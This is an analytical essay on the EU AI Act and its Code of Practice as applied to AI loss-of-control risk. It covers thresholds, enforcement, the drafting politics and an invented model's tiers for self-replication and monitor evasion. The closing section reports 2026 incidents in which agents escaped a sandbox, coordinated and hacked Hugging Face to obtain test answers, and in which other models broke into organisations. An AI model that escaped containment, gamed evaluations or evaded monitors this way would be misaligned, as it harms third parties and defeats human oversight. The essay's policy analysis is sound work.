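*Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, lists many risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks. Several come from the debate about loss of control: "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that interfere with critical infrastructure. The list also includes discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy, so the groups that had campaigned together for different reasons could all find their own concern in it. The legislators add that the level of a risk depends partly on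 how autonomously a model acts and which tools it can use.

The recital is cautious. The legislators write only that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to control and the other listed dangers. The largest harm they describe is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This is far smaller than the harm people at FLI feared.

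The EU's Court of Justice has long held that recitals have no binding force of their own. A recital can help to interpret an unclear article, but it cannot create a duty or override an article. If a provider tests its model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks but never checks whether the model resists being shut down, the Commission cannot fine it for ignoring Recital 110. The Commission can try to fine it for breaching Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks, and use the recital as evidence that the legislators meant loss of control to be one of those risks. The provider may reply that its own model poses no foreseeable danger of this kind, and the dispute would then be about evidence. But the recital makes it very hard to argue that the law does not cover loss of control at all.

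### Which models qualify

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, sets out two ways a model can come under the stricter rules. It can have high-impact capabilities, measured with suitable tools and benchmarks, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models. The Commission can act on its own or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* shows that these start with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation used in training.

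The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros.

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more per parameter.

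| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | no |
| 600 billion, of which 40 billion are active for each token | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | no |

The second model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The third uses only some of its parameters at a time, and only the active ones count in the estimate. It has three times as many parameters as the first model but needs less than a third of the computation. The law counts cumulative computation, so further training can bring a model above the threshold.

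A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the model's classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must show, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

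### Is computation a good measure of danger?

Critics object that computation is a poor proxy for danger, and they have a strong case when the danger is loss of control. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. The threshold also counts only the computation used in training. According to Recital 110, a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the potential to remove its safeguards all influence the risk, but none of them adds to that total. A developer could give the 70-billion-parameter model in the table broad access to a bank's computers, and it would still be below the threshold.

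The usual reply is that the threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk, and must change the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes this necessary. A practical argument for counting operations is that developers plan large training runs long in advance and know roughly how much computation they will take. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, on the Act's reasoning, providers should know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold. Capabilities are often clear only after training, and according to Mishcon de Reya the legislators accepted that some may become clear only after release. A rule based on capabilities alone would therefore start to apply rather late.

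This is a reasonable defence of the threshold as an early warning. It is less convincing for models below the threshold, because someone has to notice them first. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* gives that job to the scientific panel and the AI Office. The Commission must then find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A mediocre model with one dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers, might not meet the test on capabilities, and the Commission would have to rely on its impact.

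### What providers must do

Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models have four main duties:

- They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
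- They must publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that openly release a model, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission's page on the article also mentions a general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

The rules described so far would do little to prevent a loss of control. The relevant duties apply only to models with systemic risk. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on against attack.

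The duty to mitigate is the most important one for loss of control, and also the vaguest. Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a provider must stop. In 2023 FLI wanted providers to need permission to release a model, but the Act does not require it. A provider that finds signs of deception in testing must mitigate the risk, but the Act does not specify whether it should retrain the model, restrict its tools, monitor it more closely or abandon the release. The negotiators left such details to codes of practice and, later, to technical standards. Standards carry more legal weight because a company that follows one is presumed to comply.

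It is not entirely clear when these duties begin. According to the Commission's page on Recital 114, providers should carry out the most important evaluations before a model's first release and keep reducing risks throughout its life. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But the legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, which comes close to the exemption that Microsoft had requested.

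### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission enforces these rules itself, through the AI Office, while enforcement of the EU's data protection law depends on authorities in 27 countries. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers, backed by fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose and legal basis of the request, set a deadline and warn the provider of the possible fine for a wrong or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes a request.

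If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without showing that the provider's answers were insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The negotiators removed independent testing as a routine duty, but it is still possible when the Commission decides to use it.

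Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The first power covers only Articles 53 and 54, which set out the general duties and require foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It omits Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. To demand better safeguards, the Commission must therefore use the second power, which requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". That evaluation could take months. Restricting or withdrawing a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", although a provider would almost certainly go to court if the Commission did so without testing the model first.

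A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments. Christoph explains that the Commission can make them legally binding and then close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million it amounts to 15%. Christoph notes that the ceiling is lower than under the EU's data protection law (4%) or its law on online platforms (6%). He also reports a reduced ceiling of 1% for providers that withhold information or refuse access. However, the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the same 3% for breaking the rules, withholding information or giving false information, refusing access, and ignoring a required measure.

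Before fining a provider, the Commission must hear the provider and show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue may not be enough to make developers comply. The hypothetical developer in the Brussels effect example earns €10 billion a year, and following EU rules everywhere costs it €250 million a year. Its maximum fine would be €300 million, so ignoring the rules would look cheaper if it thought the chance of a maximum fine in a given year was below five in six. Regulators rarely catch offenders that reliably or start with the maximum. The threat of having its model withdrawn from the EU market is much stronger, because the developer earns €2 billion a year there.

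However, withdrawal only ends European sales, and the developer can keep running the model elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, even a recall would achieve little, since nobody can collect the copies people have already downloaded.

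## The Code of Practice and its duties on loss of control

Article 55 leaves open how providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) points out that this could leave developers and regulators unsure whether a company is doing enough. The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to settle such questions. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The duties on loss of control are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

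### Who wrote the chapter

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Its chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Marietje Schaake, a former MEP; and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who leads the International AI Safety Report and has warned that AI could cause human extinction. One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2022 study of the Brussels effect.

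When FLI lobbied for the Act in 2022, it was an outsider that barely mentioned loss of control. Two years later, some of the people drafting the detailed rules had worried publicly about loss of control for years. But the Commission and a board of national representatives had to approve their text. The drafters also had to deal with comments from nearly 1,000 participants and published three drafts before the final version, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

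### What a signature means, and who gave one

The European Commission hosts the official text on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways.

The Code has limited legal effect. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach of the Act. The Code is also not binding law, so the Commission has to show a breach of the Act to fine a signatory that ignores part of it. Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office promised signatories a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025, and more leniency over fines.

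Companies that do not sign the Code must show that their own methods work equally well, which takes far more effort, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). Paul Nemitz, a director at the Commission until 2025, and Amin Oueslati, who works at The Future Society, add that the Commission could give the Code general validity, which would make it the official yardstick for non-signatories too.

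In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups whose governments had opposed binding rules in 2023, also signed. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter would not apply to them. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

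Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the Code's duties on loss of control but has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complaining of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had announced its refusal in February, months before the text was final. Meta cannot therefore have been reacting to the final wording, though it may have disliked the drafts. Google did sign, although Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports Google's warning that the EU's rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not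 on the list of signatories.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes they name include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own.

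Loss of control is one of the Code's four "specified systemic risks". The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For these three, the drafters mainly had in mind people who use a model to do harm, whereas in a loss of control the model itself is the source of the danger.

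A signatory must assess all four risks for every model the chapter covers, so it cannot skip loss of control by arguing that the harm is not reasonably foreseeable. It can still conclude that the risk is tiny, but only after testing for it and showing how it reached that conclusion.

The definition covers only loss of control over *a model*, a limit that matters for people who fear extinction. If people gradually handed important decisions to AI systems that all worked as intended and could be switched off, this would not count as loss of control. Signatories must also consider risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power, which cover part of that scenario, but these are not among the four compulsory risks.

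Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, objected to the whole list. The company, which hosts openly available models, wanted developers to concentrate on immediate concerns and called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks. It also feared that the list would shut out smaller developers and researchers. That concern is serious only if the Act's threshold catches many small companies. The chapter's drafters shared that worry and urged the Commission to update the threshold, because hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Cyber offence is also hard to separate from loss of control, because the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's own network was a cyberattack that no human had ordered.

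### How the list changed between drafts

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; mass manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | No separate tier |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination, among others | "Additional risks for consideration", such as those to infrastructure and public security |
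| Third draft, March 2025 | The present four | Optional, now including discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Compulsory if the provider's own analysis finds them to be systemic |

*EU AI Act in Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the first draft's six risks. Assessing the risk of loss of control was compulsory from the first draft to the last. Automated AI research is no longer listed as a separate risk, but the final definition of loss of control includes it as a possible cause.

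Most of the fight over the list was about discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked governments to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" optional. The two competitors used identical wording, and the third draft did what they asked. (Torchio and Goodger date the change to the second draft, but then the companies would have had no reason to request it.)

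CDT, a digital rights organisation, reports in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters gave a different reason, namely that other laws, such as the EU's data protection law, deal with these risks better. CDT replied that those laws do not cover the risks from general-purpose models. In a joint letter of March 2025, which CDT (2025) published, civil society groups also objected that if a provider never selects an optional risk, it can argue that it need not tell the companies building on its model about that risk.

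The final version of the Code still distinguishes between systemic risks, because only the four specified risks are compulsory whatever the provider finds. It does drop the separate list of optional risks, and providers must now consider discrimination when they look for further risks. Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because they read it as no longer distinguishing between systemic risks, but that reading is too generous.

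The allies who had brought general-purpose models into the Act fared unequally in the drafting of the Code. Those worried about weapons and loss of control kept their risks on the compulsory list, while the rights groups saw discrimination taken off it. One likely reason is that the largest developers already had internal policies on catastrophic risks and so had less to lose from rules about them. An anonymous source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies did push back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that it was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

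### Did the companies have too much influence?

Providers had better access than other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the chairs held dedicated workshops with model providers, and that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations took part only in larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on each other's questions and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant recalled being told that only minor changes were still possible. Nemitz and Oueslati add that towards the end the Commission showed the latest text to a few leading US companies but not to the other participants.

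The consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting also had ties to the industry. Wavestone, for example, had won a partner award from Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took this to the European Ombudsman. This is the weaker part of their case, because by the groups' own account the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted also said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

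Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true of the number of participants but not of access to the chairs. Google, Meta and Microsoft argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. This is hard to defend for discrimination, because the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights. The argument is stronger for external testing, because the Act's recitals allow providers to test their models internally, while the Code makes outside evaluators the default.

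Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to involve civil society. The Commission also had a practical reason to listen to the companies, because a voluntary code would have achieved little if no leading developer signed it. But the need for signatures gave the companies leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati criticise officials for measuring the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed.

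On loss of control, the companies' influence shows mainly in what the final text omits. Torchio and Goodger, who thank experts from FLI and so are not neutral on this, write that the late deletions included whistleblower protection and assessments of whether a provider's safety framework is adequate. The assessments were only partly deleted, since signatories must still assess their own frameworks at least once a year. The final text mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Without firmer protection, an employee who knows that a test went badly is less likely to tell the AI Office.

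### An invented model, from framework to release

Suppose a signatory is about to finish Heron, a model that can work on a computer for days without supervision. The company, tests and figures below are invented, but the steps come from the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

The company first needs a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For loss of control, the company chooses 100 tasks in which an agent tries to rent a server, install a working copy of a model there and keep it running after the testers withdraw its access.

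| Tier | Test result | Safeguards the framework requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Succeeds in fewer than 50% of tasks | The company logs what the agent does |
| 2 | Succeeds in 50% or more | A monitor can halt the agent at any time, and the agent cannot rent computers |
| 3 | As in tier 2, and evades the monitor in 5% or more of runs | No release and no further training until new safeguards work |

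The framework must also include the company's estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached. The company approves the framework at least two weeks before Heron's release, and the AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Office therefore sees the tiers no later than about a week before release. It may see them much sooner, because the framework is also due within four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that Heron falls under the stricter rules.

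Next, the company identifies Heron's risks, which automatically include loss of control. It has to work out how this might happen and writes a scenario in which Heron, while managing a customer's cloud account, copies itself to another server so that nobody can interrupt its task. The company can decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

The company then tests Heron, which succeeds in 31% of the tasks in the first round. Signatories must try to bring out everything a model can do, with tools at least as good as those its users are likely to have, and must guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. So the company tests Heron again with better tools and more computing time, and it reaches 44%. The company must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though a verbal rating such as "unlikely" and "high impact" is enough.

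Outside evaluators also test Heron. The company could skip outside testing if Heron were no more capable than an earlier model that counts as safe, or if the company had searched early and found nobody qualified. Neither exception applies. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and have suitable access, including to the version of Heron with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests. The evaluators measure a success rate of 47%, and Heron evades the monitor in 2 of 100 runs.

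The company now has to decide which tier Heron is in. Signatories must add a safety margin to account for weaknesses in their tests, and this company has chosen ten percentage points. A result of 47% therefore counts as up to 57%, which puts Heron in tier 2, even though it never reached 50% in any test.

Tier 3 is harder to rule out. The measured evasion rate is 2%, below the 5% threshold, but with only 100 runs the true rate could be as high as 7%. The Code mentions large enough samples as one way to show that a test is valid, so the company repeats the test 1,000 times. Heron evades the monitor 20 times, which is still 2%, but the plausible range now ends at about 3%. The company concludes that Heron has not reached tier 3.

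Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Heron's risks are acceptable only with the tier 2 safeguards, so the company builds the monitor, removes the tools for renting computers and decides not to publish the weights. It then tests Heron again, including with people who try to get around the safeguards. The Code requires safeguards that are appropriate and hold up against attack, but it does not prescribe these particular measures.

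The company also has to secure its computers against Heron. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among the possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees. They list sandboxes (isolated environments meant to keep a program from reaching other systems) as protection against a model that tries to copy its own weights. A signatory may choose a different measure that achieves the same purpose.

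Finally, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, under what conditions it would stop being acceptable, and how the company made the decision. It includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each, any available reports from the outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing Heron over the next six months. The Office would learn of both the 31% and the 47%, and it can ask for more samples.

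The full report is due by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send it up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. In either case, the company can release the model without waiting for the Office to respond or getting the auditor's approval that FLI had wanted.

### After the release

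The duties continue while Heron is on the market. If the company later wants to let Heron rent computers, it must repeat the full assessment and finish a new report before offering the change to customers, because the change affects what the model can do in the world and undermines the reasons given in the original report. Serious incidents and near misses can also make a new report necessary. If Heron is among the company's most capable models on the market, an updated report is also due every six months, unless Heron has not changed, is no riskier than a model that counts as safe, or will have a more capable successor within a month.

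Heron's maker must also give independent researchers free access to the model after its release, again with an exception for models no riskier than an existing safe one. The company cannot take legal action against the researchers over their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing customers' data. It also cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This outside research is a useful check because it does not depend on the company's choice of tests.

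The public sees much less than the AI Office because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### The provider sets its own limit

Heron's maker chose 50% as the start of tier 2. Had it chosen 80%, the same results would have put Heron in tier 1 even with the safety margin, and the company could have released an equally dangerous model with only a log of its actions. Critics can fairly object that a company with a commercial interest in releasing the model decides how much risk the public must bear. EU law, by contrast, does not let the operator of a nuclear plant decide how much radiation its neighbours may receive.

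The chairs and vice-chairs did not answer this objection in the statement they issued with the Code (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). They mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and recommend reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

The Code offers a partial answer. Signatories must justify their tiers to the AI Office, and their frameworks must be state of the art. With only 5 to 15 providers, a company that chose 80% while its competitors chose 50% would stand out, and the Office could argue that its framework is inadequate and that it has therefore failed in its duty under Article 55 to mitigate a systemic risk. There is also good reason not to write a number into the Code, because nobody knows at what success rate on such tasks a model becomes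 dangerous, whereas radiation limits rest on decades of data about radiation's effects. A fixed number might also soon be obsolete, or lead developers to train their models to score just below it.

These arguments work well against a single careless company, but much less well if all the leading developers relax their limits together. The Code defines best practice as what providers of such models accept among themselves. The state of the art is supposed to go beyond that, but with so few developers, the Office would have little else to compare a framework with.

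The Office could change this before the Code is revised. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the Office, so it could publish minimum tiers for loss of control, or at least examples of tiers it would consider too lax. A company that disagreed could still argue before the Court of Justice that the Act itself contains no such minimum.

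## The Hugging Face breach and the first use of the EU's powers

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had signed the Code of Practice. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. It was unclear whether the duties covered these incidents, because most of the harm happened while the companies were testing their models.

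### Three incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account. The company was testing how well two of its models, the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test.

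METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not discover its agents' likely role until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had gone public.

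The breach fits the Code's definition of loss of control fairly well. Nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents during the attack, and the company could hardly shut them down before it knew what they were doing. The breach falls far short of the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control. The known damage makes it a "deviation", the mildest grade on the scale by Stix and colleagues.

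On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that someone had misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. Anadolu Agency named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reported that the tests went back to April. On this account the models did not have to escape from an isolated environment. The Anthropic case is therefore a weaker example of loss of control, unless the models recognised that their targets were real and carried on anyway.

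The third case became public around the beginning of September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, dates this activity to the spring and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. The known damage was trivial. The case merits a regulator's attention because it took so long to come out, but the delay alone does not show that OpenAI had difficulty stopping the agents once it tried.

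### From private briefings to formal requests

Both companies told the Commission about the break-ins before they told the public. Commission officials confirmed this on 31 July, according to The Indian Express, and said they would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally". They could do so from 2 August, when the AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect, though the Commission still described informal technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice".

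The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while an article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. 29 August was the Saturday of the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, posted about the matter on LinkedIn.

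The EU sent two sets of requests for information, according to the Mondaq article. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other was about copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) presented the requests as a response to the summer's incidents, which is only partly true.

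Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Mondaq article describes such requests as legally binding for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one or gives misleading answers. For some other kinds of AI system, a company may ignore a simple request.

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers had to be precise about the measures they planned. According to Hennis, the Commission did not say when the report had arrived or which article of the Act it came under. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI had also notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but a notification is not necessarily a formal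 serious incident report.

In a speech to the Act's scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the questions about security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She spoke of the requests again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, without naming any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that the AI Office had sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

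The Commission seems to have asked about the incidents themselves only later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), reporting from a meeting with Virkkunen in Lisbon, says that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, says that the Commission asked in October. Either way, the Commission had held its powers for at least two months before it formally demanded details of the incidents.

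According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested.

Explaining the questions, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall view, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Some cases had reached the Commission through the press. A duty to report cannot help with incidents a company has not noticed, and may not help with those it considers too minor to count.

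Employees are another possible source of information. Help Net Security describes an online tool that lets engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider write to the AI Office anonymously and answer follow-up questions. This partly makes up for the whistleblower protection that the drafters dropped from the Code, but the tool only protects people whose employer cannot work out who wrote.

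### Is a test exempt from the Act?

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models that are not yet on the market or in service, so that a university or start-up can try out an idea without first doing the paperwork for a finished product. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the regulatory news service MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear what follows when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

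Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. The wording supports this view, because an internal evaluation of a model's hacking skills is testing in the ordinary sense of the word, and Article 2 contains no exception for tests that go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic could still be liable under other laws, such as those on hacking, but the AI Office does not enforce those.

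Risto Uuk of FLI, who helped start the campaign for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, disagrees. He told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. He has a point about the purpose of the exemption. Leaving tests unregulated is reasonable if they affect only the people running them, but not once an agent is inside somebody else's network.

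The wording supports his argument less well. "Testing in real-world conditions" most naturally describes a company deliberately trying out its system outside the laboratory, as a carmaker does on public roads. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents from reaching the outside world by cutting them off from the internet. To agree with him, a court would have to count an accident as a test. The argument is slightly stronger against Anthropic, because its test environments were connected to the outside world, but that was also a mistake.

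The Commission has suggested another reason the exemption might not apply. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by the two companies, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If internal use counts, the exemption ends much earlier than companies have assumed. (The next section discusses how far this applies to models that a company only ever uses itself.) But the argument is stronger for a model that helps staff with their daily work than for one being tested, because if testing a model places it on the market, it is hard to see what an exemption for testing before that point would still cover.

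Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act should be sufficient for frontier models, but that it would need an update if the exemption turned out to be as broad as some lawyers say. In his view the danger begins when the technology is available, and waiting until a company decides to launch a product is too late. MLex paraphrases his worry as being about AI that can "enter the market on its own". This is legally doubtful, since it is a provider that places a model on the market, and an escaped model would reach the public without anyone having offered it for sale.

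The Commission also seems to consider effects in the EU important, since it asked both companies which incidents had affected Europe. Such effects would help to show a systemic risk, because the Act's definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, and they would give the Commission a practical reason to act. But the definition describes the risks a provider must address once the Act applies to its model. It doesn't determine whether the Act applies to a model still being tested, so harm in Europe probably cannot overcome the exemption without one of the other arguments.

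Bloomberg's sources made a less ambitious argument, saying that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then treat the escape as evidence that the provider had failed in its duties to assess risks and protect its computers, without having to regulate the test itself. This argument works only if those duties already applied to at least one of the models involved.

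### What counts as a serious incident

Even when the Act applies, a provider has to report only serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), under which an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
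- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, the disruption was not irreversible, and a platform where developers share AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. That leaves two possibilities. If the agents had reached personal data, this might have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The cost of investigating and repairing the hacked network might also count as serious harm to property if it was large enough, though Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

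*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) nevertheless concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable. This view is defensible, partly because the definition includes the word "indirectly", but it is open to challenge.

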